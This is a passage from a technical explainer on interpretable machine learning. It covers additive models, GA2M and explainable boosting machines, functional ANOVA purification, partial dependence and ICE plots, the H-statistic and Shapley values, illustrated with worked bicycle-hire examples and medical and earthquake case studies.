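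So the same model is additive in log-odds but has interactions in probabilities. We can compute the exact prediction from its curves on either scale, but we can read the effect of a fever from one curve, without knowing anything else about the patient, only in log-odds. A PDP of this model drawn in log-odds has exactly the same shape as the model's own curve, but one drawn in probabilities would average the two patients' rises of 11 and 16 points and match neither.

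Hastie and Tibshirani chose log-odds for practical reasons. If the curves added up directly to a probability, the total could fall below 0 or above 1, whereas log-odds can take any value. A different overall level of risk in the population also changes only the constant, which is convenient for researchers who already know that level and want to find out what raises or lowers it.

### What the form rules out

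On the link scale, no feature can change the shape or size of another feature's curve. If a fever adds 1 for one patient, it adds 1 for every patient. On the original scale, the size of the effect can vary, as with the two patients. But the inverse of the link is an increasing function, so a change that raises the prediction for one row raises it for every row.

The right link can therefore remove some interactions. The multiplicative model of the bicycle shop predicts 4, 5 and 6 hires on cold, mild and hot working days, and three times as many on holidays. On a logarithmic scale, its temperature curve has the values 1.39, 1.61 and 1.79, and a holiday adds 1.10 to each. The total for a hot holiday is 2.89, and e^2.89 is about 18, three times the 6 hires on a hot working day. The model is a GAM with a log link. Hastie and Tibshirani use the same idea for survival after a heart transplant,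 where the terms add up to the logarithm of a patient's relative risk. Their curve for age is roughly flat up to 45 and then rises sharply.

No link can do this for model B, in which warm weather reduces hires on working days and increases them on holidays. If we trained an ordinary GAM on model B's hires, with all six combinations equally common, backfitting would produce model A. The GAM's temperature curve would be -2, 0, 2, the same as model B's PDP after centring. The GAM's forecasts would have to use this curve, whereas model B's forecasts would still be correct and only its plot would be misleading.

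Doctors already make some decisions in this additive way. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* cites the SAPS II and APACHE II scores, which add up points for separate measurements. This makes the additive form familiar, but someone still has to check whether the effects add up on the chosen scale.

### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

The best-known argument for building readable models is Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; journal version 2019). She mainly criticizes explanations that consist of a second, simpler model. If such an explanation agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and the user can't tell which cases those are. So in any particular case, the user has no good reason to trust the explanation or the black box behind it.

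Rudin objects that the second model may use different features even if its outputs match the first model's perfectly. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to judge whether a defendant is likely to be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a model that includes race can approximate a score that uses only age and criminal history.

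This objection doesn't apply to a PDP, which involves no second model. Rudin suggests calling many so-called explanations "summaries of predictions", and a PDP fits that description well. But her other complaint, that a summary can omit what a person needs to check a decision, does apply. COMPAS requires more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of them, more than half of forms will contain an error, and a defendant who can't see how each input affected the score will struggle to find it. Rudin also suspects many judges don't know that the score doesn't include the seriousness of the current charge. If COMPAS were a published GAM, anyone could see that it had no curve for seriousness.

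These are good reasons to prefer a readable model if one predicts well enough. Rudin thinks one usually does when the features are meaningful, but that claim needs its own evidence. Her argument also applies to readable models other than GAMs, since additivity is one of several restrictions that she says can make a model readable. One of her examples is a list of three rules for predicting arrest. The first rule applies to males aged 18 to 20, so it involves an interaction between age and sex.

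She also argues that people can handle only about seven things at once, and a GAM can easily exceed that. Caruana and colleagues trained a second model, for readmission to hospital within 30 days, with 4,456 terms. For one patient, it predicted a 93% risk, compared with an average of 9%. The six largest terms, all for drugs, add up to 1.54 in log-odds. This multiplies the odds by 4.7, not by three as the paper says, and is enough to raise the risk from 9% to about 31%. The rest of the increase comes from the other 4,450 terms. No doctor would read the full, exact explanation, and the six terms that a doctor might read only summarize it.

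### The asthma curve

The standard example in favour of GAMs began with a large American project in the mid-1990s to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. But a less accurate system, which learned readable rules, found that patients with a history of asthma were *less* likely to die than others.

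Asthmatic patients with pneumonia did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. If hospitals had used a model that learned this pattern to decide which patients to send home, they would have withheld the intensive care that kept asthmatic patients alive.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same thing. They knew several ways to fix it, such as retraining without the asthma feature, but according to Caruana and colleagues, the researchers rejected the networks because they couldn't find out what else was wrong. For instance, pregnant women might also have received especially intensive care, and a network could have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The researchers instead chose logistic regression, a linear model whose asthma weight anyone could see and change.

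Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained their additive model on 9,847 patients from the project. It learned the asthma pattern again, and the pattern was visible in the model's curves. The curves for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also showed lower risk, perhaps for the same reason. The project's original researchers had not noticed either of these patterns. Another odd curve showed that no patient had a recorded heart rate between 40 and 120. Whoever prepared the data had apparently treated all such rates as normal and entered them as zero.

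A PDP of the neural network would probably have revealed the asthma pattern too, had the method existed at the time. For a yes-or-no feature, it takes only two averages. But those averages could hide the problem if asthma lowered the network's predicted risk for some patients and raised it for others. A GAM's curve applies to every patient, apart from any separate terms for pairs of features. Once somebody has found the problem, they can also correct the specific part of the GAM that causes it, whereas changing a PDP doesn't change the network.

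### Correcting the curves

Caruana and colleagues suggest either removing the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. They say that an editor can remove any term without biasing the predictions because the terms are centred. This is strictly true only on the link scale. Suppose the other terms give every patient log-odds of -2.2, and one more term adds 1 for half the patients and subtracts 1 for the rest. Removing that term leaves the average log-odds unchanged, but the average predicted risk falls from 13.5% to 10%. The constant may therefore need adjusting after a large edit.

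The height of the redrawn curve has to come from medical knowledge, because the records contain few asthmatic patients who went without intensive care. The usual accuracy test can't show whether the edit was right, since the test patients received the same special treatment as the training patients.

Wang and colleagues built a program, GAM Changer, that lets experts edit a model's curves. In one example, a physician worked on a model trained on the records of 26,564 children to predict who should receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the curve for body temperature, risk peaked at around 96°F. The physician saw no medical reason for 96°F to be more dangerous than 95°F, and replaced the peak with a straight line. The curve also dipped between 103 and 104°F, perhaps because doctors were waiting to see whether medicine would bring the fever down. The physician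 flattened the dip so that the model would not underestimate the risk to these children. At higher temperatures, the physician replaced several small dips with a steady rise.

After every edit, the program recalculates the model's accuracy for all patients or for a chosen group. It also records each change so that users can undo it. Editing one curve leaves the others unchanged, which makes the edit easy to understand but means that the other curves don't adjust to it. *ParamBoost* (2026) describes an alternative in which the expert sets requirements before training, for example that a curve must always rise, so that all the curves can adjust to them.

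In a recent example, Hsiao and colleagues trained an additive model, again with some terms for pairs of features, to predict lateral spreading, in which an earthquake makes the ground slide sideways. The data came from 7,291 sites in Christchurch, New Zealand, after the 2011 earthquake. In the model, groundwater less than 0.7 metres below the surface lowered the predicted risk, although engineers expect it to raise the risk because more of the soil is saturated. Only 21 sites in the training data had groundwater that shallow, and only two of those had spread.

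The researchers replaced the curves for groundwater depth and strength of shaking with smooth ones that moved only in the expected direction. They replaced the curve for distance to the river with a single step. Accuracy on test sites dropped from 80% to 75%. The edits corrected 56 wrong predictions but made 109 correct ones wrong, mostly by predicting spreading at sites where none had occurred.

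Hsiao and colleagues consider this acceptable in exchange for a model that agrees with physics. One site near the river shook strongly but did not spread. The original model predicted this correctly because it rated that combination as very safe, while the edited model rated it as dangerous and got it wrong. The researchers suggest that the site did not spread because of something missing from the data, such as soil type, and that the original model was right for the wrong reason. If so, the edited model might do better in a place with different soil, but they tested it only on other sites from the same earthquake. The experiment shows that experts can correct an additive model, but not whether the corrections improved its predictions elsewhere.

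Besides correcting the groundwater curve, the researchers also had to edit the model's separate term for groundwater depth and shaking together, which contained a similar error.

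## The case for adding a few two-feature terms

The earthquake model that Hsiao and colleagues edited is a compromise between a GAM and an unrestricted model, with one curve per feature and separate terms for some pairs:

g(E[Y]) = s0 + Σ sj(xj) + Σ sjk(xj, xk).

The second sum covers only the chosen pairs. A heat map can show each pair term, with one feature on each axis and colour showing how much the term adds at each combination of values. A prediction is still the sum of one reading from each plot, so the explanation remains exact.

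Lou, Caruana and colleagues named this kind of model GA2M in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (2013). They attributed most of the accuracy gap between GAMs and unrestricted models to the missing interactions, and argued that people can still read a model whose terms involve at most two features. Adding pair terms closed most of the gap on average across the ten data sets they tried. Model B, the bicycle-hire model with the interaction, needs only one pair term.

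### Splitting a function into terms

The theory behind these models is functional ANOVA (short for "analysis of variance"). It splits a function into a constant, a term for each feature, a term for each pair, a term for each triple, and so on:

F(x) = f0 + Σ fj(xj) + Σ fjk(xj, xk) + ...

A function of two features can be broken down into four terms, and a function of 30 features into more than a billion. A GAM leaves out every term that involves more than one feature, while a GA2M can also include two-feature terms.

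The formula alone allows endless ways to split the same function. *Functional Decomposition*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives a silly example with three features, in which the number of shoes you own is added to the first feature's curve and subtracted from the three-feature term. The terms still add up to the right function, but that curve is useless for interpretation.

Functional ANOVA prevents this with centring conditions. If we average a term over any one of its features, holding its other features at any values we like, the result must be zero. For independent features, only one set of terms meets these conditions:

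f0 = E[F]

f1(v) = PD1(v) - f0

f12(v, w) = PD12(v, w) - f0 - f1(v) - f2(w)

Here PD1 is the partial dependence on one feature and PD12 the partial dependence on two. The one-feature terms are therefore just centred PDPs.

In model B, the six predictions average 10, which is the constant. The PDP for temperature is 8, 10, 12, so the temperature term is -2, 0, 2, or 2x1. Working days average 7 and holidays 13, so the day term is -3, 3, or 3x2. Subtracting all of this from the six predictions leaves the pair term:

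| Pair term | Cold | Mild | Hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working day | 4 | 0 | -4 |
| Holiday | -4 | 0 | 4 |

This is 4x1x2, and every row and column averages zero, as the conditions require.

The terms are also uncorrelated with each other, so their variances add up to the variance of the predictions. For model B, that variance is 22.3. Temperature contributes 2.7, type of day 9.0, and their interaction 10.7, or 48% of the total.

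When features are correlated, these conditions are usually too strict. *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm* describes the usual generalization, hierarchical orthogonality. Under this condition, a pair term must be uncorrelated with any function of either of its own features, but it may be correlated with the terms of other features.

### Learning the curves, then the pairs

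The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is the GA2M in the InterpretML library. Its training has three stages.

1. **Fit the curves.** The procedure boosts one feature at a time, as Hsiao and colleagues describe, until further rounds stop helping.
2. **Rank the pairs.** A method called FAST estimates how much of the remaining error each pair of features could explain.
3. **Fit the chosen pairs.** The procedure keeps the curves fixed and boosts small trees on the remaining errors, using two features at a time.

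For model B's six equally common combinations, the first stage produces model A, as backfitting did. The remaining errors are the numbers in the table above.

FAST estimates how much each pair would help by fitting a very crude model, because fitting a full heat map for every pair would be slow. The model cuts each feature's range once, which gives four quadrants, and predicts the average remaining error in each. FAST tries every position for the two cuts and scores the pair by the lowest sum of squared errors it finds.

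For the shop, the best split separates working days from holidays and cold days from the rest (separating hot days works equally well). On working days, the average is 4 in the cold quadrant and -2 in the other. On holidays, the averages are -4 and 2. Predicting these four averages reduces the sum of squared errors over the six cells from 64 to 16, which is enough to detect the interaction, though not to reproduce it.

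FAST also saves time by keeping running totals. After computing the total error in one quadrant, it can get the other three by subtraction, without going through the data again. Lou and colleagues tested it on an artificial function of ten features, with 10,000 rows and 11 truly interacting pairs. It ranked all 45 pairs in under a second. A more accurate method, which trains separate models with and without each interaction, took almost a week.

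FAST put ten of the true pairs at the top of its list but ranked the eleventh below a false one. It does much worse when there are many pairs and too little data. With 100 features there are 4,950 pairs, and FAST needed about a million rows to reach an average precision above 0.7. An average precision of 1 means every true pair ranks above every false one.

In the third stage, Lou and colleagues build each tree by searching for three cuts together, one on the first feature and then a separate cut on the second feature on each side of it. An ordinary decision tree starts with the single cut that reduces the error most, but after the first stage no cut on one feature helps, because the curves have already captured everything that one feature can explain. In the table of remaining errors, for example, the errors average zero on cold days and on holidays.

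This stage can also correct some mistakes in the ranking. In one test, Lou and colleagues added a feature strongly correlated with one that was part of a real interaction. FAST wrongly listed the added feature as interacting too, but the weight of the false pair shrank quickly during boosting.

Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025) add in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* that an EBM averages several such models, each trained on a different subsample of the data. The finished model is a set of lookup tables, one for each curve and each pair.

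The features can also be computed from raw data such as images. Spielman and Zwolak (2026), in *Can machine learning for quantum-gas experiments be explainable?*, use an EBM to find solitons, which are waves that keep their shape as they travel, in images of ultracold gases. Before training, they reduce each image to a few physically meaningful measurements. They report that the EBM did better than a neural network trained directly on the images, and a physicist can check which measurements led to each decision.

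### One model with two opposite temperature curves

A pair term can absorb the effects of its individual features. Suppose an analyst describes model B by starting with working days, on which each step up in temperature reduces hires by 2. The analyst uses this as the temperature curve and puts the correction for holidays, 8 hires per step, in the pair term. This description is natural and its predictions are all correct, but its temperature curve slopes the opposite way from the one functional ANOVA gives.

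| | Before (cold, mild, hot) | After (cold, mild, hot) |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature curve | 2, 0, -2 | -2, 0, 2 |
| Pair term, working day | 0, 0, 0 | 4, 0, -4 |
| Pair term, holiday | -8, 0, 8 | -4, 0, 4 |
| Prediction, working day | 9, 7, 5 | 9, 7, 5 |
| Prediction, holiday | 7, 13, 19 | 7, 13, 19 |

In both versions, the constant is 10 and the day curve is -3 for working days and 3 for holidays.

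*Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) gives an algorithm for converting the first version to the second. It repeatedly takes the average of a row or column of the pair term, subtracts it from each cell in that row or column, and adds it to the matching point on a one-feature curve. In the first version, the cold column of the pair term contains 0 and -8, which average -4. Subtracting -4 changes the two cells to 4 and -4, and adding -4 to the temperature curve changes its value for cold days from 2 to -2. The hot column averages 4, so its cells become -4 and 4, and the curve's value for hot days changes from -2 to 2. Both rows now average zero, so no further changes are needed.

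The predictions can't change, because whatever the algorithm subtracts from one term, it adds to another. If the curves have nonzero averages, it moves those averages into the constant. If the model has three-feature terms, the algorithm starts with those, then processes the two-feature terms and then the curves.

One pass was enough here because all six combinations are equally common. When they aren't, fixing the rows can disturb the columns, so the algorithm has to alternate between them. Lengerich and colleagues prove that each step at least halves the amount left to move, so the algorithm converges quickly.

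They also show that the apparent type of an interaction can depend on how the model is written. Suppose a shop gets one extra hire on days that are both hot and a holiday. We could also describe this as one extra hire for heat plus one for a holiday, minus one if the day is hot, a holiday, or both. The first description uses an "and" interaction and the second an "or", but both give the same number of extra hires every day. If the four combinations of heat and holiday are equally common, purification gives the same pair term for both descriptions: 0.25 when the day is both hot and a holiday or neither, and -0.25 when it is only one of them.

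The problem also occurs with real data. Lengerich and colleagues trained boosted trees on California house prices, and the raw pair term for latitude and longitude put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. This error came from the influence of Los Angeles and San Francisco, and purification removed it. In models of criminal reoffending and of the COMPAS risk score, purification reversed the sign of many one-feature effects read directly from boosted trees.

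A GA2M needs less purification because it learns its curves before its pair terms, but it still needs some. In a model of deaths in intensive care, purification barely changed the GA2M's curve for age but substantially changed its curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function that interacts with many other features. Purification also made some curves rougher. It didn't change the model's predictions, so the roughness must already have been in the pair terms.

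A purified curve still depends on the distribution of the data used for the averages. If a quarter of the shop's days are holidays, model B's average prediction is 8.5 on cold, mild and hot days, so the purified temperature curve is flat. The curve rises if half the days are holidays and falls if none are. Lengerich and colleagues found that the strength of the effects in their COMPAS models varied considerably with the distribution they chose. They recommend using the true distribution of the data, which in practice has to be estimated. Purification therefore makes curves comparable if everyone uses the same distribution, but temperature still has no single effect that holds for every day.

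### Fitting the terms to a finished model

An analyst with a finished black box can also work in the opposite direction, by finding the curves and heat maps that best reproduce its predictions. Asashiba, Kozuma and Iwasawa (2025), in *midr*, describe an R package that does this with a method called maximum interpretation decomposition. The package runs the black box on the data and fits a sum of one-feature and two-feature terms to its predictions, with centring conditions like those of functional ANOVA. It chooses the terms that minimize the uninterpreted variation ratio:

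Σ (F(xᵢ) - S(xᵢ))² / Σ (F(xᵢ) - average of F)²,

where S is the sum of the fitted terms. The ratio is the share of the variation in the black box's predictions that the terms fail to reproduce. For model B, it is 64/134, or 0.48, with curves alone, and zero once we add the pair term.

Asashiba and colleagues tried the method on a neural network trained on 2,000 rows of data from the Friedman1 function, with five irrelevant features added. With ten curves and 45 pair terms, the ratio was 0.0012 on the training rows. It rose to 0.0053 on 2,000 new rows because the terms had partly overfitted the network's predictions on the training rows. Even so, the typical error on the new rows was only about 7% of the standard deviation of the network's predictions.

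This remainder contains any interactions among three or more features and any details too fine for the grids on which the package stores its terms. Because the remainder is an average, a low ratio doesn't guarantee a small error for any particular row. The fitted sum is also a second model, so Rudin's objection to such explanations applies.

If the remainder is negligible, though, the owner could use the fitted sum to make the predictions. The explanation would then be exact, but the outputs would differ slightly from the original model's. If the remainder is large, the owner at least knows that the curves and heat maps leave out something important, which a set of PDPs alone would not reveal.

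### How many heat maps can a person read?

Thirty features have 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, so a model meant to be read can include only a fraction of them. Even that fraction can be large. The default setting for EBMs in InterpretML selects five pairs per feature, so a model with 30 features has 150 heat maps in addition to its 30 curves. Lou and colleagues allowed up to 1,000 pairs, far more than a few, in the models that did so well in their accuracy comparison.

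Pair terms also remove one of the GAM's main conveniences, a single curve for each feature that holds for every row. To find the effect of temperature in a GA2M, the reader has to start with its curve and add the relevant slice of every heat map that includes temperature. With 150 pairs among 30 features, each feature appears in ten heat maps on average.

A GA2M also can't represent interactions among three features. Suppose the shop has two equally busy branches, the first following model B and the second following model A. On a hot working day, the first gets 5 hires and the second gets 9. The best model with only pair terms predicts 7 for both, because the temperature-by-day heat map must be the same at both branches.

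Even a single heat map can be hard to interpret. Koike (2026) complains in *BAM* that the pair terms in EBMs and similar models have irregular contours and sharp local fluctuations, which an expert can't sensibly compare with what is known about the subject. His alternative, the Bivariate Additive Model (BAM), restricts each pair term to a single smooth hill or valley. Eight numbers fully describe each term: its height, the two coordinates of its centre, its rotation, and its width in each of four directions.

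BAM adds up a fixed number of hills and valleys, and training determines which two features each one uses. At first, each axis is a weighted mixture of all the features. Training gradually concentrates the weight on one feature, then fixes that choice and refines the shape. BAM has no separate one-feature curves, but a term becomes an ordinary curve if both its axes end up with the same feature. The result depends on the random starting point, so Koike trains each model ten times and keeps the one with the lowest training error.

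One example uses three two-feature terms to predict who survived the sinking of the Titanic. The first raises the predicted odds of survival most for women in first class, the second lowers them most for older passengers in third class, and the third raises them most for women travelling without siblings or a spouse. For one passenger, who died, the terms contribute 0.005, -2.012 and 0.097 to the log-odds. Adding the constant of -0.010 gives a total of -1.92, or a 13% chance of survival.

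Koike compared a BAM with 15 terms against other models on six data sets. On 17,379 rows of bicycle-hire data, where interactions are strong, the root-mean-square error was 99.8 hires for an EBM without pairs, 66.0 for BAM and 49.4 for an EBM with pairs. BAM's 15 simple shapes therefore achieved about two thirds of the improvement that the EBM's free-form heat maps did. On four of the other data sets, BAM was slightly less accurate than the EBM without pairs, and on the Titanic data the differences were too small to matter.

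BAM is therefore most useful when a few strong interactions dominate. Its terms are simpler, but Koike measured only their accuracy and didn't test whether people understand them better. The simple shapes also bring back the problem that purification solves, because a hill over hot holidays combines the effect of heat, the effect of holidays and their interaction in one term. Koike leaves for future work whether a different set of hills could give the same predictions.

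## What one-feature curves lose when features interact

Pair terms are worth the extra heat maps only if the one-feature curves leave out something that matters. We can calculate exactly how much the curves leave out for the two bicycle-hire models, model A, which has no interaction, and model B, which has one.

### Two models with the same plots

Models A and B have the same PDPs for temperature (8, 10, 12) and type of day (7, 13), but on a hot working day model A predicts 9 hires and model B predicts 5. Someone who has only these plots can't tell which model they came from.

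Many other models have the same plots. We can replace the 4 in model B's last term, 4x1x2, with any number, and neither plot will change, because x1 and x2 both average zero. If the number is -4, warm weather increases hires from 1 to 13 on working days and reduces them from 15 to 11 on holidays, the reverse of model B's pattern.

Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2014), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, point out that nobody can see from a PDP alone whether a model is additive. They generated 1,000 rows from the formula

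Y = 0.2X1 - 5X2 + 10X2 × [X3 ≥ 0] + noise,

where the bracket is 1 if X3 is at least zero and 0 otherwise, and each feature is spread evenly between -1 and 1. The slope in X2 is therefore 5 for half of the rows and -5 for the other half. They trained boosted trees on these rows, and the PDP suggested that X2 had no meaningful effect on the predictions.

Combining all the PDPs doesn't help. If we centre each one and add them to the average prediction, the total for model B on a hot working day is 10 + 2 - 3 = 9, which is model A's prediction. The total also matches model A's prediction in every other cell of the table. A sum of one-feature curves is always an additive function, so it can reproduce a model only if the model is additive on the scale of the plots.

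### The best additive curves for model B

Perhaps some other pair of curves would describe model B better than its PDPs do. To check, let S be any additive function of temperature and type of day. Its average squared error splits into two parts:

average of (B - S)² = average of (B - A)² + average of (A - S)².

Normally there would also be a term for the product of the two differences, but here it is zero because B - A is the pattern 4x1x2, which averages zero at every temperature and on both types of day, while A - S is a sum of one-feature curves. The first part is 64/6 = 10.67 whatever S is, and the second is smallest when S is model A. So the PDPs are the best additive curves, which is why a GAM trained on model B's hires learns the same ones.

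The same argument applies to any model whose features are independent. The remaining error is the total variance of the interaction terms in the functional ANOVA. For model B, this is 48% of the variance of its predictions.

That percentage depends on the data as well as the formula. If holidays made up only a quarter of the shop's days, the interaction would account for 54% of the variance. If the shop never opened on holidays, the interaction would account for none of it, and a single temperature curve would describe every forecast.

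### Where the missing 48% goes

Suppose customers behave as in model B. One shop forecasts with model B and shows its staff the PDPs. A second shop with the same kind of customers forecasts with a GAM and shows its staff the GAM's curves, which have the same shapes as the PDPs. Neither shop's staff can see the interaction in the curves, but the first shop's forecasts still account for it, while the second shop's do not.

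An analyst can measure the first gap more easily than the second. The first shop only has to run model B on its own rows and compare the results with the sum of the curves. That comparison gives an R² of 0.52, which random variation in the number of customers doesn't affect. The second shop has to compare its forecasts with actual hires. If actual hires vary randomly around model B with a variance of 10, the GAM's average squared error is 20.67, and the analyst can't tell from that figure alone that about half of it comes from an interaction. They would have to train a more flexible model and see whether the error falls.

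### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

Fitting or drawing one-feature curves better can't restore an interaction, because their sum is additive by definition. How much is lost depends on the function.

One-feature curves miss nearly all of the signal in Goldstein and colleagues' formula, because the interaction between X2 and X3 accounts for 99.8% of the variance, excluding noise. A GAM trained on data from this formula would learn a nearly flat curve for X2 and predict almost the same value for every row. The curve would show exactly how the GAM uses X2, but the GAM's predictions would be useless.

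When a function has no interactions, restricting a model to one-feature curves can be an advantage. Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018), in *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, generated 50,000 rows from a complicated but additive function. A GAM's typical error was 0.02, while a neural network's was 0.14. They attribute the difference to the network's layers, which mix all the features and so introduce combinations that the function doesn't contain.

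Adding a pair term keeps the explanation exact and includes the interaction, but a single curve can no longer show the effect of temperature. The explanation also gets longer. For ten features with three values each, a GAM takes 21 numbers, while a GA2M with every pair takes 201.

A GA2M can't represent interactions among three features, and leaving them out can lose just as much. Suppose a model's output is x1x2x3, where each feature is -1 or 1 with equal probability. All of its one-feature and two-feature PDPs are flat, and a GA2M trained on it would predict zero for every row. So adding pair terms solves the problem only if interactions among three or more features are small.

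### One curve for each row

Defenders of PDPs can reply that readers can look at the individual curves as well as the average. Software computes the ICE curve of every row to draw a PDP, so it can plot these curves too without running the model again.

With many rows, the curves start at different heights and overlap, which makes their shapes hard to compare. Goldstein and colleagues therefore suggest a centred version that subtracts each curve's value at a reference point, usually the lowest value of the feature. All the curves then start at zero.

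| Change in predicted hires since "cold" | Cold | Mild | Hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, working day | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Model A, holiday | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Model B, working day | 0 | -2 | -4 |
| Model B, holiday | 0 | 6 | 12 |

Model A's curves coincide, while model B's spread apart. Goldstein and colleagues also plot the slope of each curve and the standard deviation of the slopes at each point. For model A, every slope is 2 hires per step, so the standard deviation is zero. For model B, the slopes are -2 and 6 hires per step, with a standard deviation of 4.

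Goldstein and colleagues applied these plots to a random forest trained on the Boston house-price data. The PDP for the age of a district's homes was largely flat, with perhaps a slight fall. The centred curves rose for some districts and fell for others, ending up to about 14% of the price range apart. Their slopes were close to zero up to an age of about 60 and diverged above it. They then coloured the curves by the number of rooms. The predicted price tended to rise with age in districts whose homes had more rooms than the median, and to fall in the others.

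ICE plots can also show that a flexible model has not learned an interaction. Goldstein and colleagues generated data from X1² + X2 plus noise and fitted a GAM that included an interaction term for the two features. The ICE curves for X1 were nearly parallel, so the interaction term contributed little. In such a case, the PDP alone would describe the feature's effect well.

Herbinger and colleagues point out that ICE plots show that curves differ but not which feature is responsible. Colouring the curves by a feature's value helps if the analyst already suspects that feature, but with complicated interactions the colours may not form a clear pattern. The shop example has only two distinct curves because there is one other feature, with two values. A model with 30 features can have a different curve for nearly every row.

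### Measuring the strength of an interaction

An analyst with no particular suspect can calculate a score for every pair of features. The H-statistic, which Friedman and Popescu proposed in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, compares the two-feature PDP with the sum of the two one-feature PDPs:

H² = Σ (PD12 - PD1 - PD2)² / Σ (PD12)².

All the PDPs are centred, and the sums run over the rows of the data. H² is the share of the variation in the two-feature PDP that remains after subtracting the one-feature PDPs.

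Model B's only features are temperature and type of day, so its two-feature PDP is the model itself. H² is therefore the interaction's share of the variance, 0.48, which gives H = 0.69. For model A, H is zero, so H is enough to distinguish the two models even though their one-feature PDPs are the same.

However, H doesn't show what the interaction looks like. If we change model B's 4x1x2 to -4x1x2, H stays the same, even though warm weather now has the opposite effect on each type of day. The analyst still has to plot the two-feature PDP to see the direction.

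H can also be high for an interaction that barely affects the predictions. Suppose the shop adds a term 0.1x3x4 to model B, where x3 and x4 are new independent features that are -1 or 1 with equal probability. Neither feature has an effect of its own, so H for the pair is 1, the highest possible value, even though the term changes each forecast by only 0.1 hires. To find influential interactions, Friedman and Popescu suggest dividing by the variation in the whole model's predictions instead, which lowers H² for this pair to about 0.0004.

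A similar statistic measures how much one feature interacts with all the others together, which needs one calculation per feature instead of one per pair. An analyst can first use it to find the features that interact with any others, then examine the pairs that include them. Another version tests whether three features interact in a way that their pairwise interactions don't explain.

In a trained model, H is rarely exactly zero, because the model picks up chance patterns in its training data. To find out how large H could be by chance, Friedman and Popescu use the following procedure:

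1. Fit an additive model to the data.
2. Create artificial outcomes by shuffling that model's errors among the rows and adding them to its predictions.
3. Train the full model on the artificial outcomes and calculate H.
4. Repeat this several times and compare the results with the H from the real data.

They tested the procedure on 5,000 artificial rows with 100 features, only eight of which affected the outcome. Three of those eight appeared in a single product. With ten repetitions, the statistic clearly identified all three as interacting. Including interactions also made the model more accurate. The full model's average error in estimating the true function was 18% of the error from the best constant guess, compared with 43% for an additive version.

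Herbinger and colleagues object that H has no accepted threshold for a strong interaction. The comparison with artificial data partly answers this by showing whether an H is larger than chance would produce, but it doesn't show whether the interaction is large enough to make the PDP misleading. They add that H has the same weaknesses as the PDPs used to compute it, including their reliance on unrealistic rows when features are correlated.

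### Separate curves for separate regions

For model B, a PDP computed from working days alone is exact for working days, and the same is true of holidays. Herbinger and colleagues developed a method, GADGET, that searches for such divisions automatically. It uses recursive partitioning, the approach that builds decision trees:

1. Compute centred ICE curves for the features of interest.
2. Try dividing the rows by the values of each feature, and measure how much the curves within each part still differ from that part's average.
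3. Keep the division that leaves the smallest differences, and repeat the search within each part.

In model B, every temperature curve differs from the average by 4 hires at each end. Dividing the rows by type of day reduces these differences to zero, so the method can stop. This gives two PDPs, with values of 9, 7, 5 for working days and 7, 13, 19 for holidays. Unlike the H-statistic, the method shows both which feature is responsible and what its effect looks like.

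An earlier method, REPID, also divided the data this way, but for one feature at a time. The regions for temperature could then differ from those for humidity, and the reader had to keep track of both. GADGET finds one set of regions for several features together. Herbinger and colleagues prove that it minimizes the interactions involving those features and that it works with several kinds of effect curve besides the PDP.

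The earlier rental curves for working and non-working days are regional PDPs of this kind. The method could also help detect unfair treatment. Herbinger and colleagues warn that a model trained on biased data may learn the bias, and that averaging over everyone can hide it. They give data on the COMPAS reoffending score as an example.

Two regions are enough for model B because type of day has only two values. If x2 were instead a continuous scale from -1 to 1, such as the share of local workers on leave, the slope in temperature would still vary within each region. Dividing the scale into two equal regions would leave a quarter of the interaction's variance unexplained, and eight equal regions would leave 1/64. But with 30 features, eight regions would require 240 curves, so the added accuracy requires more plots, as it does with pair terms.

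### Shapley values and partial dependence

Shapley values, a popular alternative to PDPs, explain one prediction at a time. They come from game theory, where they are used to share a payoff among players. Here the payoff is the difference between one prediction and the average prediction, and the players are the features. The method fixes the features at their actual values one after another, in every possible order, and records how much the average prediction changes at each step. A feature's Shapley value is the change from fixing that feature, averaged over all the orders. SHAP is the best-known family of algorithms for estimating these values.

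For a hot holiday, model B predicts 19 hires, 9 above its average of 10. If we fix the temperature first, the average prediction rises to 12, so temperature gets 2 and type of day gets the other 7. If we fix the type of day first, the average prediction rises to 13, so type of day gets 3 and temperature gets the other 6. Averaging the two orders gives 4 for temperature and 5 for type of day.

| Shapley value of temperature in model B | Cold | Mild | Hot |
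|---|---|---|---|
| Working day | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Holiday | -4 | 0 | 4 |
| Average | -2 | 0 | 2 |

For each day, the two Shapley values and the average prediction add up exactly to the forecast. But the working-day row would mislead anyone who read it as a curve, because it is zero at every temperature even though model B's forecast for working days falls from 9 to 5 as the weather warms. The fall appears instead in the Shapley values for type of day, which are -1 on a cold working day and -5 on a hot one.

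*Do Not Trust Additive Explanations* (Gosiewska and Biecek, 2019) questions whether people can rely on additive explanations of models that aren't additive, and proposes a method that detects interactions when explaining a single prediction. On a hot holiday, listing the interaction separately would give 2 for temperature, 3 for type of day and 4 for the combination, so nobody would have to decide how to split the 4 between the two features.

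The average row of the table is -2, 0, 2, the same as model B's centred PDP. Averaged Shapley values match the centred PDP for any model with independent features, as long as the Shapley values use the same averages as PDPs. Shapley values divide each interaction term equally among its features, and each share averages zero at every value of a feature. An averaged Shapley curve therefore loses the interaction terms, as a PDP does.

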